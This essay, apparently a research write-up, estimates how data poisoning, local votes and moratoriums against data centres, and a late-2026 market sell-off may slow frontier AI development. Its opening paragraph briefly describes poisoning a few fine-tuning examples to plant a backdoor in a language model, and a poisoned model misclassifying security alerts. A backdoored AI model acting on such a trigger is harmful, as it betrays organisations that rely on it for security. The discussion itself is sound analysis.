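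Smaller developers are more exposed to poisoned and withheld data. They have less money to filter and license data, and many adapt a public model using a small set of examples, where a few poisoned ones can plant a backdoor. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) shows how a poisoned model can misclassify security alerts, which would hurt an organisation relying on it to detect intrusions. Segre notes in *Envenenar la IA* that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation of their training data, and that lawyers still debate whether people who poison data are liable if a model then harms someone else.

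Withholding data also hurts scrupulous developers more than others. The team that built Apertus, an open Swiss model, applied crawler blocks retroactively, removing pages that earlier crawls had collected lawfully (*Apertus*, 2025). OpenAI's GPTBot faced the most restrictions of any crawler the team checked, but blocking it now doesn't remove the copies OpenAI may already have.

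## Local opposition to data centres: how much computing power it removes

Developers can copy, buy or generate more text, but they cannot run chips without a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. In the United States, a town or county usually has to approve the building, so a few thousand residents can block a data centre that a frontier developer needs. Residents did this far more often in 2026 than in earlier years, and some state governments also began to pause new projects.

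### What voters restricted in November 2026

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of them in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Voters favoured new limits in 40 of the 41, according to the National Law Review. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

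Other outlets give different totals. Mother Jones counted "nearly 40" measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave 45, from a tracking website the morning after the vote, when five places had yet to report. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, counted 47, but wrote in one place that all but one had passed and in another that 44 had. Late results can't explain the differences, because the totals include every measure on the ballot, whether or not its result was in. The lists probably differ over what qualifies, since some of the votes were only advisory and Harwood's rule covered industry in general. The safest figure is 41, because the National Law Review gave it after all the results were in and Trapnell's count agrees.

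The measures varied widely in strength. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, all in Ohio, banned data centres outright. Four other Ohio towns banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some communities adopted pauses as short as 180 days. For frontier developers, a 25-megawatt cap amounts to a ban because they want much larger sites. One group of buildings under construction for Anthropic in West Virginia will use 720 megawatts, about 29 times the cap. A 180-day pause delays a project by six months at most, and not at all if the developer was still waiting for electricity.

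Most of these places are small. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes in total, or about 5,700 per measure, with 77 per cent in favour of restriction. Outsiders can link few of the measures to a specific large project, but one exception is in Janesville, Wisconsin, where voters must now approve any development costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. Ballotpedia reports that the city council had been considering an $8 billion campus there that would use 800 megawatts. The campus could still go ahead, but its developer now has to win another vote first.

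### State pauses and promised pauses

A state can close far more land to data centres than a town can. Slade and colleagues report that six candidates for governor who supported a moratorium (a temporary legal ban on new data centres) won in November, four of them taking the office from Republicans. In *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), Cleanview, a firm that tracks construction by satellite, counts nine states whose current or incoming governor has imposed a pause or pledged one. These states account for 41 per cent of the country's planned data centre capacity.

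Texas matters most. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had already paused all new data centre connections to the power grid while the state audited it. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him, promised to immediately halt new approvals and construction. Her promise goes further than Abbott's pause, which still let companies build sites that generated their own electricity or already had a connection. In October, for example, the developer Crusoe began work on 450 megawatts of capacity for Microsoft at Abilene.

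Many of the earlier state proposals would have changed very little. State legislatures received more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states considered a moratorium. Maine's legislature passed one that would have lasted until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Maine had less than five megawatts of data centres planned at the time, so the law would have had almost no effect on AI development, whereas a lasting pause in Texas could have a very large effect.

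### Contested, delayed and cancelled projects

Journalists often treat contested, delayed and cancelled projects as the same thing. A contested project has organised opponents but may open on schedule. A delayed project opens later than planned. A cancelled project is one that a developer or government has abandoned, at least at that site.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. This finding is widely repeated, but some newspapers understate it by saying only that the 75 projects met opposition. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, overstates the second-quarter result by presenting the full $68 billion as blocked. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* describes the same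 45 projects as blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch's published summary doesn't say how many of the 75 first-quarter projects were only delayed.

Two other trackers count only projects that stopped. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers January to September and finds that about half of the cancelled investment fell in the last three months. For those same three months, the research firm Relae counted 16 projects that stopped after community pushback, compared with seven a year earlier (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

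| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Value | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | $130 billion (75 projects) | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | $68 billion (45 projects) | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap News | January–September | At least $260 billion | Cancelled |
| Heatmap News | July–September | About $130 billion | Cancelled |
| Relae | July–September | $64 billion (16 projects) | Cancelled |
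| Heatmap News | Early October | About $1 trillion | Contested |

Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so any estimate of lost computing power based on these counts is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. Random Lengths News adds that the total omits some projects stalled by state pauses in Texas and New York. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion.

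Opposition is growing. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and that the projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. New York City uses about ten gigawatts at its peak. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In an August 2026 Heatmap poll, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home.

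Heatmap also finds that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. By value, though, the cancelled projects make up only about a quarter of the $1 trillion being contested. Some contested projects are still undecided, so that share may rise. The largest projects, which matter most to frontier developers, may also survive opposition more often.

### How much of the shortfall opponents cause

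Many data centres open late without any opposition. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) estimated in May that about 60 per cent of the capacity scheduled for the following year would open on time, and that this share would fall to roughly half over two years. Developers had scheduled 36.3 gigawatts for 2027. If 60 per cent of that opens on time, about 14.5 gigawatts will open late or never.

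Opponents can't be responsible for the whole shortfall. Goldman found that only about 72 per cent of data centres had historically opened on time. At that rate, 10.2 gigawatts of the capacity scheduled for 2027 would be late anyway, so only about 4.4 gigawatts of the shortfall comes from delays getting worse. Even if opponents caused all of that increase, they would account for about 30 per cent of the shortfall. Their real share is probably smaller, since Goldman names shortages of equipment and labour as the most common causes of delay. But this estimate leaves out projects that residents defeat before a developer schedules an opening date.

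Planned capacity is also more than companies intend to build. Developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site, so a refusal at one of the others does them little harm. By April, companies in Texas had requested more than 410 gigawatts of new large grid connections, nearly five times the state grid's record demand.

Forecasters came to disagree about how much opposition mattered. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the projects due to open in 2026 would be late. The firm blamed limited power, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) adds that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction.

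Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reject this view. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that checks individual sites against permits and satellite images. Over the previous six months, their forecast for data centres that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) were building for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 per cent, and their forecast for rented sites by less than 5 per cent. They argue that most cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no agreement with an electricity company, and could never have opened in 2026.

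This is the best evidence that local opposition has barely reduced the computing power available so far. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in discrediting rival forecasts, but satellite images are a better guide than press releases to whether a building will open within months. The argument is weaker for later years. A project that had no equipment in 2026 might still have opened in 2029 without local opposition. And although Knuhtsen and colleagues could say in June that moratoriums were overwhelmingly in places with few data centres, the promised pause in Texas would affect a state with many.

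Local opposition can also affect financing. Dagens PS reports that American banks now check for local support and permits before they lend, because they don't want to spend time on a project that a council later stops. A failed project may therefore be recorded as a financing problem when local opposition was the cause. Conversely, a developer that has run out of money may withdraw and let its opponents take the credit.

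Some data centre projects fail for reasons other than local opposition. Microsoft gave up a lease in Essex, England, where it had planned to install about 23,000 Nvidia chips, because the site might not get electricity until after 2030. Seoul Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper citing the Financial Times, reports this case alongside at least 47 large American projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026.

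### Where a blocked project goes

A new restriction may not apply to a project that already has its permits, because state law often protects a developer's vested right to finish what an authority has approved. Local refusal can also fail for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later.

Without such protection, a developer can change the design or look for another site. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, large companies buy land in several places in advance, and developers increasingly withdraw before a formal vote so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public defeat. They then move to a friendlier county, submit a smaller or altered design, or choose old industrial land where they need fewer approvals. Five of Relae's 16 cancellations were withdrawals, and some of those projects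 may reappear under another name.

Companies can also avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually from gas. This removes the objection that data centres raise other people's bills, but it requires new permits and leads to new complaints about pollution.

Opponents can then still cause trouble for a project, as they have for a campus that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle in New Mexico. The campus is part of Stargate, the building programme that supplies OpenAI with computing power. The developers planned two separate gas power plants, each with emissions just below the limit at which stricter rules apply. The state received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use cleaner fuel cells instead.

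The fuel cells still needed gas, and the state's land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May federal regulators began a full review, which meant the pipeline could not open that August. Oracle had told investors to expect the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029. That would delay a large, well-funded site for a frontier developer by about two years. Local opponents were only one cause of the delay, and Knuhtsen and colleagues consider such cases rare, but they also say that organised opposition slowed every step.

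Companies can move abroad but have not yet done so on a large scale. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) reports, citing the consultancy DatacenterHawk, that companies leased 13.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in North America, 3.4 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1.1 in Europe in the third quarter of 2026. North America took about three-quarters of the world's new leases in the same quarter that American cancellations reached a record. Its share should have been lower if opponents were driving large numbers of companies overseas.

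### Why existing sites gain value

When a county bans the construction of data centres, finished sites nearby face less competition and their owners can charge higher rent. The National Law Review reports early signs that sites with power and full approval are becoming more valuable for this reason.

Vacant data-centre space was already scarce. The worldwide vacancy rate for rentable capacity fell from 3.5 per cent to 1.8 per cent in a year, mainly because demand grew quickly. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) quotes a regional director saying that neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI computing capacity, will pay more than hyperscalers to get space on time.

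If a blocked site leaves ten companies competing for space that only nine can have, rents rise and the company that can pay least will probably go without. Frontier developers have more money than most other users of computing power, so they may lose very little of it, while universities, smaller AI companies and ordinary cloud customers lose more. Frontier developers would still pay higher prices, which would leave them with less money for chips.

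### From gigawatts to days of delay

The trackers mostly count dollars, so the first step in estimating delay is to convert dollars to electrical capacity. Cleanview estimates that the data centres started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. It counts 38 gigawatts of construction starts over twelve months, which suggests a cost of roughly $30 billion per gigawatt. Developers often announce much smaller sums, which seem to leave out most of the chips. The Janesville plan comes to $10 billion per gigawatt, and a Wisconsin campus planned for OpenAI and Oracle comes to about $4 billion. The $260 billion of cancellations that Heatmap counted represents about 9 gigawatts at $30 billion per gigawatt, or 26 gigawatts at $10 billion.

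Only some of that capacity would have opened without the opposition. The Financial Times figures include an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that about 35 per cent of planned American projects are viable. The table below assumes that 35 per cent of the blocked capacity would have opened in the low case and 50 per cent in the high case. No published data show how much blocked capacity is built elsewhere instead, so the table assumes 90 per cent in the low case and 50 per cent in the high case.

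A reasonable guess is that frontier development uses a fifth of AI computing power, since the five leading developers use less than half of the world's total and OpenAI devotes about half of its own to research and training. Cleanview counts 58 gigawatts under construction in the United States. If most of that is for AI, about 11.6 gigawatts will serve frontier research and training. In the low case, frontier developers outbid other users and bear only a tenth of the loss. In the high case, they bear 40 per cent because opponents concentrate on the largest sites.

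| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity cancelled, January–September 2026 | 9 GW | 26 GW |
| Share that developers would otherwise have built | 35% | 50% |
| Share of this that they build elsewhere | 90% | 50% |
| Capacity lost for good | 0.3 GW | 6.5 GW |
| Share meant for frontier research and training | 10% | 40% |
| Frontier capacity lost | 0.03 GW | 2.6 GW |
| Loss as a share of 11.6 GW | 0.3% | 22% |
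| Delay, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year | 9 hours | 34 days |

The two cases differ by a factor of about 90. If developers would have built 35 per cent of 15 gigawatts, but moved four-fifths of that elsewhere and shared the remaining loss evenly with other users, the delay would be about two and a half days. This is a better central guess than the midpoint of the two cases, because every assumption in the high case favours a long delay.

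The high estimate rises from 34 days to 58 if better algorithms depend entirely on computing power, because the divisor in the formula falls. Relocated sites may also open late. Until they open, the loss of frontier capacity in the high case is 5.2 gigawatts instead of 2.6, which puts developers about 80 days behind. They would recover part of that lag when the sites opened.

None of these delays would affect computing power immediately. A typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, so most projects that opponents stopped in 2026 could not have opened before 2028.

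### Whether companies would cut research

One objection to these figures is that companies would ration their customers before they cut research. A developer short of computing power could slow its free service, lower usage limits or raise prices. Free users bring in so little income that making them wait would cost almost nothing. The objection is convincing for losses of 1 or 2 per cent of computing power, and the delay to research could then be close to zero.

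The high case would be harder to absorb. A developer that divides its computing power equally between research and customers would have to take more than a fifth of its customers' share to protect its research fully. It would then have to turn away businesses as well as free users, which would reduce its income and weaken its case to investors. Rationing customers' access protects research well for a few months but could reduce the budget for chips if the shortage lasted for years.

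### When local refusals become a growth cut

Opponents of data centres can reply that nine months of cancellations are only the beginning. If more places refuse data centres every year, the cancellations slow the growth of computing power rather than cause a one-off loss.

Pauses in a fixed set of states would not have that effect. If all nine states imposed lasting pauses and half of their planned capacity moved elsewhere, new capacity would be about 20 per cent lower than planned. If frontier developers bore a proportional share of that loss, they would fall about a month behind. Once they had adjusted, growth would continue at its old rate from the lower level. If nine-tenths of the capacity moved, the delay would be about six days.

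Refusals would have to keep spreading to lower the growth rate of computing power. By the earlier calculation, opponents would have to remove another tenth of the expected computing power each year to add two weeks of delay annually, not counting blocked capacity that is built elsewhere. If half of the blocked capacity moved, they would have to block a fifth of the expected computing power every year, even as companies got better at avoiding them.

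Relocation could become harder, however, as more places close to data centres. Companies need sites with both spare electricity and willing neighbours, and some regions have far fewer of these than others. Goldman expects demand to strain the grid in the mid-Atlantic states, the centre of the country and the Northwest, and thinks these regions may eventually have to turn data centres away. It expects much less strain in Texas and Georgia, which have more power plants on the way. In the third quarter, three of the world's four busiest leasing markets were in Texas. If Hinojosa closes Texas to new projects, many companies refused elsewhere will lose the place they would have gone instead.

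Construction figures so far show no lasting fall in growth. Developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the third quarter, down from a record 11.7 in the second, but they started another 4.6 gigawatts in October alone, nearly double the figure for October 2025. Cleanview calculates that if November and December match October, the fourth quarter will set a record of about 14 gigawatts. Some companies may have hurried to start before new governors took office, in which case starts could fall sharply in 2027. If starts stayed down for several quarters while chips and loans were still available, that would be much better evidence that opposition had slowed growth than the number of ballot measures that passed.

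## A market crash: whether falling share prices slow the research

A shortage of loans could stop data centres in every state at once, including those whose neighbours would welcome them, while local refusals stop only one site at a time. In autumn 2026 technology shares fell steeply and lenders grew wary of AI. This was the first test of whether a crash would slow frontier development, as some people hope. Companies keep the chips they already have when share prices fall, so development slows only if they then spend less on computing power or research. By early December most of them were still increasing their spending.

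### From a share price to a training run

A company whose shares have fallen raises less money by selling new ones. Lenders also charge it more interest or refuse to lend, because its shareholders may not supply more money if things go wrong. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave suffer first, since they depend on loans. If they can't borrow, they order fewer chips and start fewer data centres. Because a data centre takes up to two years to build and training a model takes months more, a credit squeeze would mainly delay models that developers had planned to release one to three years later.

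Other funding or other buyers can interrupt this sequence. A company that pays for its chips out of its own income doesn't need a lender, and a chip that one buyer gives up can go to another. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, which summarises a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, says that buyers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems due to be made in 2027 and 2028. Memory freed by a cancelled order may therefore just go to the next customer.

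Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing with partners such as Amazon and Google. According to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*, the company warned in the prospectus for its November share sale that these partners need outside finance to build data centres and buy chips, so tighter credit could delay or reduce the capacity it has contracted.

### Who pays from income, loans and new shares

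The largest companies pay mostly from income. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts five companies' planned capital spending (money for long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) at up to $828 billion in 2026. Amazon accounts for $220 billion, Alphabet for up to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion, Meta for up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns xAI, for up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, only Microsoft generated more cash from its operations than it spent on such assets.

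The gap between income and spending is still fairly small. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* covers five companies, with Oracle in place of SpaceX. They spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, so income covered about 86 per cent. Without borrowing or drawing on savings, they could still have spent nearly 90 per cent more than they did a year earlier.

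Lenders treat these companies very differently from weaker borrowers. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* measured how much spreads, the extra interest borrowers pay over a safe benchmark, rose in the three months to early December.

| Borrower | Main source of money | Rise in spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Income, topped up with bonds | 0.15 |
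| Chipmakers | Sales | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | Loans they will repay from future rent | 1.18 |
| Oracle | Loans far larger than its cash income | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | Loans it will repay from customer contracts | 5.57 |

On $10 billion of new debt, these increases would cost CoreWeave about $557 million a year and Alphabet about $15 million. The largest companies can easily afford the increase. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* reports that Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $440 billion of bonds in 2027. Hyperscalers' spreads on ten-year bonds rose by about half a percentage point during 2026, which would add $2.2 billion a year to the cost of that borrowing, or less than 0.3 per cent of $828 billion.

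CoreWeave's position is worse, though its bond yields exaggerate the problem. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, explains that the company rents buildings for 15 years or more but rents computing capacity to customers for shorter periods. In October, bond prices implied a more than 60 per cent chance that it would miss a payment. Its unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5 per cent in early December, but it doesn't plan to borrow more on those terms before 2028. It expects to pay 7 to 7.5 per cent on its next loan, because lenders could seize the chips if it failed to pay. That loan should cover more than 90 per cent of the associated capital spending.

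Companies that have built little face the most serious shortage of money. SB Energy, a developer with $430 billion of contracts, mostly from OpenAI, needs $174 billion and hasn't completed any data centres. It has paused its plan to sell shares. Nebius, another neocloud, had raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needs for five gigawatts of planned capacity.

### The fall in shares and lending

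Lending tightened before the worst falls in share prices. According to Parekh's figures, companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates that month for the first time in more than three years. In mid-October CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week. On 30 October the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 2.9 per cent in a day.

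Two days after the midterm elections of 3 November, the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value. Reuters reported the following Monday that some banks had become reluctant to finance more AI projects, even with guarantees from companies such as Anthropic or Google. The Dutch bank ING put about $500 million of its data-centre loans up for sale. Other banks bought insurance against default, which could partly offset the reluctance to lend, because a bank that passes on 20 to 50 per cent of a loan's risk can lend more.

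In the worst week, which ended on 20 November, the Nasdaq lost 10 per cent, its largest weekly fall since March 2020, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned that month amid a personal scandal, and the company's shares fell 23 per cent that week. The board reinstated him the following Monday, but the shares recovered only briefly. By 25 November the yield on one CoreWeave bond was close to 18 per cent, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

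Share prices fell again on 4 December, after news that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Even before that news, an index of three companies with close ties to OpenAI (Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank) was 45 per cent below its June peak, according to World Journal's *OpenAI營收踩煞車 AI股反彈踢鐵板 7,500億美元採購承諾牽動供應鏈*.

### What companies continued to spend

Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion. The five companies in the PYMNTS count also more than doubled their capital spending, from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion. But companies placed many of the orders behind these figures before the sell-off, so the figures are limited evidence of how it affected spending. Forecasts from Dell and HPE, which sell AI servers, are better evidence. Both companies raised their annual revenue forecasts in late November, though investors still sold their shares.

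Only some kinds of lending fell. Sales of securities backed by American data-centre loans were 19.9 per cent lower in the three months to early November than a year before. But hyperscalers had issued $296 billion of bonds by November, according to Goldman, which was more than the bank had forecast for the whole year.

Most companies still plan to spend more in 2027. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Alphabet expects to spend "significantly" more in 2027, and that Oracle plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from $55.7 billion. Moody's expects the five largest American hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, compared with more than $800 billion in 2026. The exception is Microsoft, which cut its 2026 forecast from about $190 billion to about $170 billion.

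Investors expect more companies to follow Microsoft. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers thought that at least one hyperscaler would announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies to spend more. Nvidia has said it will be "disciplined and selective" about financing its own customers. That could hurt neoclouds more than a further fall in their share prices.

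### Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's budget

Anthropic raised a record sum during the sell-off. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1,127 million shares at $83 each, including extra shares sold to the banks running the sale. About 23 million of these came from its founders. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) adds that companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic itself therefore received about $118 billion before fees, some of it from its own suppliers.

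Within a week Anthropic's shares were trading well below $83. The new shareholders lost money, but Anthropic kept what it had raised. Computing cost the company about $5 billion in the third quarter, so $118 billion would pay for nearly six years at that rate. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments at $900.9 billion, about 7.7 times what it raised. If the share price stays low, the next share sale will raise less.

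OpenAI is more exposed to a long downturn. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The $10 billion reduction equals three months of the cash it expects to burn in 2027, and it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it has no immediate need to cut research.

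The more serious risk is that OpenAI's revenue stops growing. It expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA, but in November it was still earning at a rate of about $50 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level and OpenAI cut nothing, it would burn about $95 billion in 2027 instead of $40 billion, and its $130 billion would last about 16 months. OpenAI had also expanded its plans before the sell-off, raising its target for spending on computing by more than 40 per cent between February and July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

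Pressure to earn more could slow research even if total spending didn't fall. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI executives told staff to treat revenue growth as their guiding aim before the company goes public. If OpenAI moved a tenth of its computing power from research to serving customers, it would fall about 30 days behind, by the earlier formula. Executives didn't mention computing power in that instruction, and OpenAI could also try to raise revenue by releasing a better model sooner.

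### If capital spending stayed flat for two years

If companies spent the same amount in 2027 and 2028 as in 2026, they would still buy more computing power each year, because chips improve. The research firm TrendForce estimates that spending by nine large cloud companies grew 2.06-fold in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). The computing power of all AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 2.5 by 2.06 suggests that each dollar buys about 1.2 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier.

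Chips already installed would also keep working after a crash. If the computing power bought each year has grown 2.5-fold annually, the total in use at the end of 2026 equals 1.67 times that year's purchases. If each dollar buys 20 per cent more computing power every year, two years of flat spending would add 1.2 and 1.44 times the 2026 purchases, bringing the total to 4.31. The world would then have about 2.6 times as much AI computing power at the end of 2028 as it had two years earlier. Even if spending halved at once and stayed there, the total would grow by almost 80 per cent over the same period.

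The delay depends on how fast spending would have grown without the crash. The table's estimates rest on three assumptions: frontier developers keep their share of the chips, algorithms improve threefold a year, and computing power returns to growing 2.5-fold a year after 2028. Effective compute would then grow 7.5-fold a year. The last column shows the delay if algorithmic progress depends entirely on computing power.

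| Spending without a crash | Growth in computing power by end of 2028 | Shortfall if spending is flat | Delay | Delay if algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year, as in 2026 | 6.3x | 59% | 5 months | 12 months |
| Rises 57% (TrendForce), then 25% | 3.8x | 32% | 2 months | 5 months |
| Rises 25%, then 6% (UBS) | 3.0x | 15% | 1 month | 2 months |

The 25 per cent in the second row is a guess, because TrendForce's forecast covers only 2027. The UBS forecast, reported in Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, dates from before the sell-off. If UBS was right, spending was going to level off anyway, so a crash that stopped its growth completely would delay the research by only one or two months.

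The estimate ignores chips that wear out, but these make little difference over two years. At these growth rates, 84 per cent of the computing power in use at the end of 2026 came from chips that companies bought in the previous two years.

A slowdown that continued after 2028 would matter far more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research group METR, compares two setbacks that would delay AI systems able to do a month's work. If the length of the tasks AI can complete took twice as long to double, these systems would arrive 4.8 years later. If AI could currently complete tasks only half as long, but improved at the same rate as before, they would arrive 0.6 years later. A crash followed by a full recovery is more like the second setback.

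### Whether a crash would break the growth in investment

Nvidia's shares have crashed before without any visible effect on frontier research. Todd (2024) pointed out in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* that they fell 60 per cent in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year, and training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. But AI companies needed much less outside money then, so we can infer little from 2022 about a crash that cuts off loans.

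One reader of the essay argued that a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. AI improves because computing power and algorithms improve, and both depend on rapid growth in investment and in the number of researchers. A crash would interrupt that growth. The reader contrasted AI with the iPhone, whose development depended less on investment. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to spend it on better phones.

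Todd agreed that a large, lasting fall in spending on computing power would slow AI considerably. But he argued that shares could crash without such a fall, since hyperscalers' income doesn't vary much with the economy, and that past investment had already determined much of the coming growth. A cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances could have attracted more money. The reader then became less worried that lower investment and slower progress would reinforce each other. Todd also conceded that his argument that spending could hold up in a crash had become weaker, because companies now borrowed more and spent more relative to their revenue.

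Some evidence suggests that capability depends on computing power. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms. In both families, the length of task a model could complete rose with training compute at a similar rate, although it levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

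In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht goes further than Todd. He expects a crash to lower developers' valuations and reduce their access to computing power, but not to stop progress. He thinks many researchers care more about the mission than the money, and that funding for the next few years of building is "mostly committed". In his view, a crash would mostly hurt investors who bet on the wrong AI future. For example, some are funding a few giant computing hubs to serve the whole world and others are funding separate hubs for each country, but these bets can't both succeed.

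The weak point in this argument is that committed spending may not happen. Moody's counts $2.8 trillion of commitments by the five largest hyperscalers that mostly don't appear in its measure of their debt. About $1 trillion of that is rent for data centres whose leases haven't begun. A landlord who hasn't finished such a building may still need a loan, and the tenant's commitment doesn't guarantee one. Companies can also withdraw from some commitments. For example, Anthropic can withdraw from a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule.

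### What earlier busts left behind

Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq fell by about 78 per cent, yet the number of internet users grew from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Telecom companies had laid far too much cable, and many went bankrupt. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, notes that demand eventually caught up and the networks were used.

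That precedent applies less well to frontier AI. Internet use could spread over cables that companies had already laid, but each new generation of frontier models has needed much more computing power than the last. The cables also lasted for decades. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who points out that AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years. He doubts that cheap old chips would help newcomers challenge large companies that can afford the latest ones.

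If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its chips would keep running. Its lenders would want to rent out or sell the equipment, and frontier developers would be among the most likely customers. Those developers could lose sites that CoreWeave had not finished, but they might get its existing capacity more cheaply.

More money is also at risk this time. Parekh puts AI investment at 3.6 per cent of American economic output, compared with peaks of 1.1 per cent for the internet and telecoms and 2.2 per cent for the railways. If AI investment fell by half, the economy would lose spending worth 1.8 per cent of output, more than internet and telecoms investment at its peak.

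The "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s are closer to what opponents of AI hope for, because money for research itself dried up. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for running AI programs, collapsed. People usually put its value at about half a billion dollars. The five companies planning to spend $828 billion in 2026 would spend that much in about five hours. Money left the field then largely because AI had failed to do what its promoters promised.

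Investors in 2026 worried more about costs than about whether the technology worked. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in a month to reach $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's revenue, however, was flat after the release of GPT-6.2, which looks more like the start of an AI winter. If customers stop paying more for better models, spending and share prices will both fall, but the fall in share prices won't be what slows the research.

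### Efficiency, China and the military

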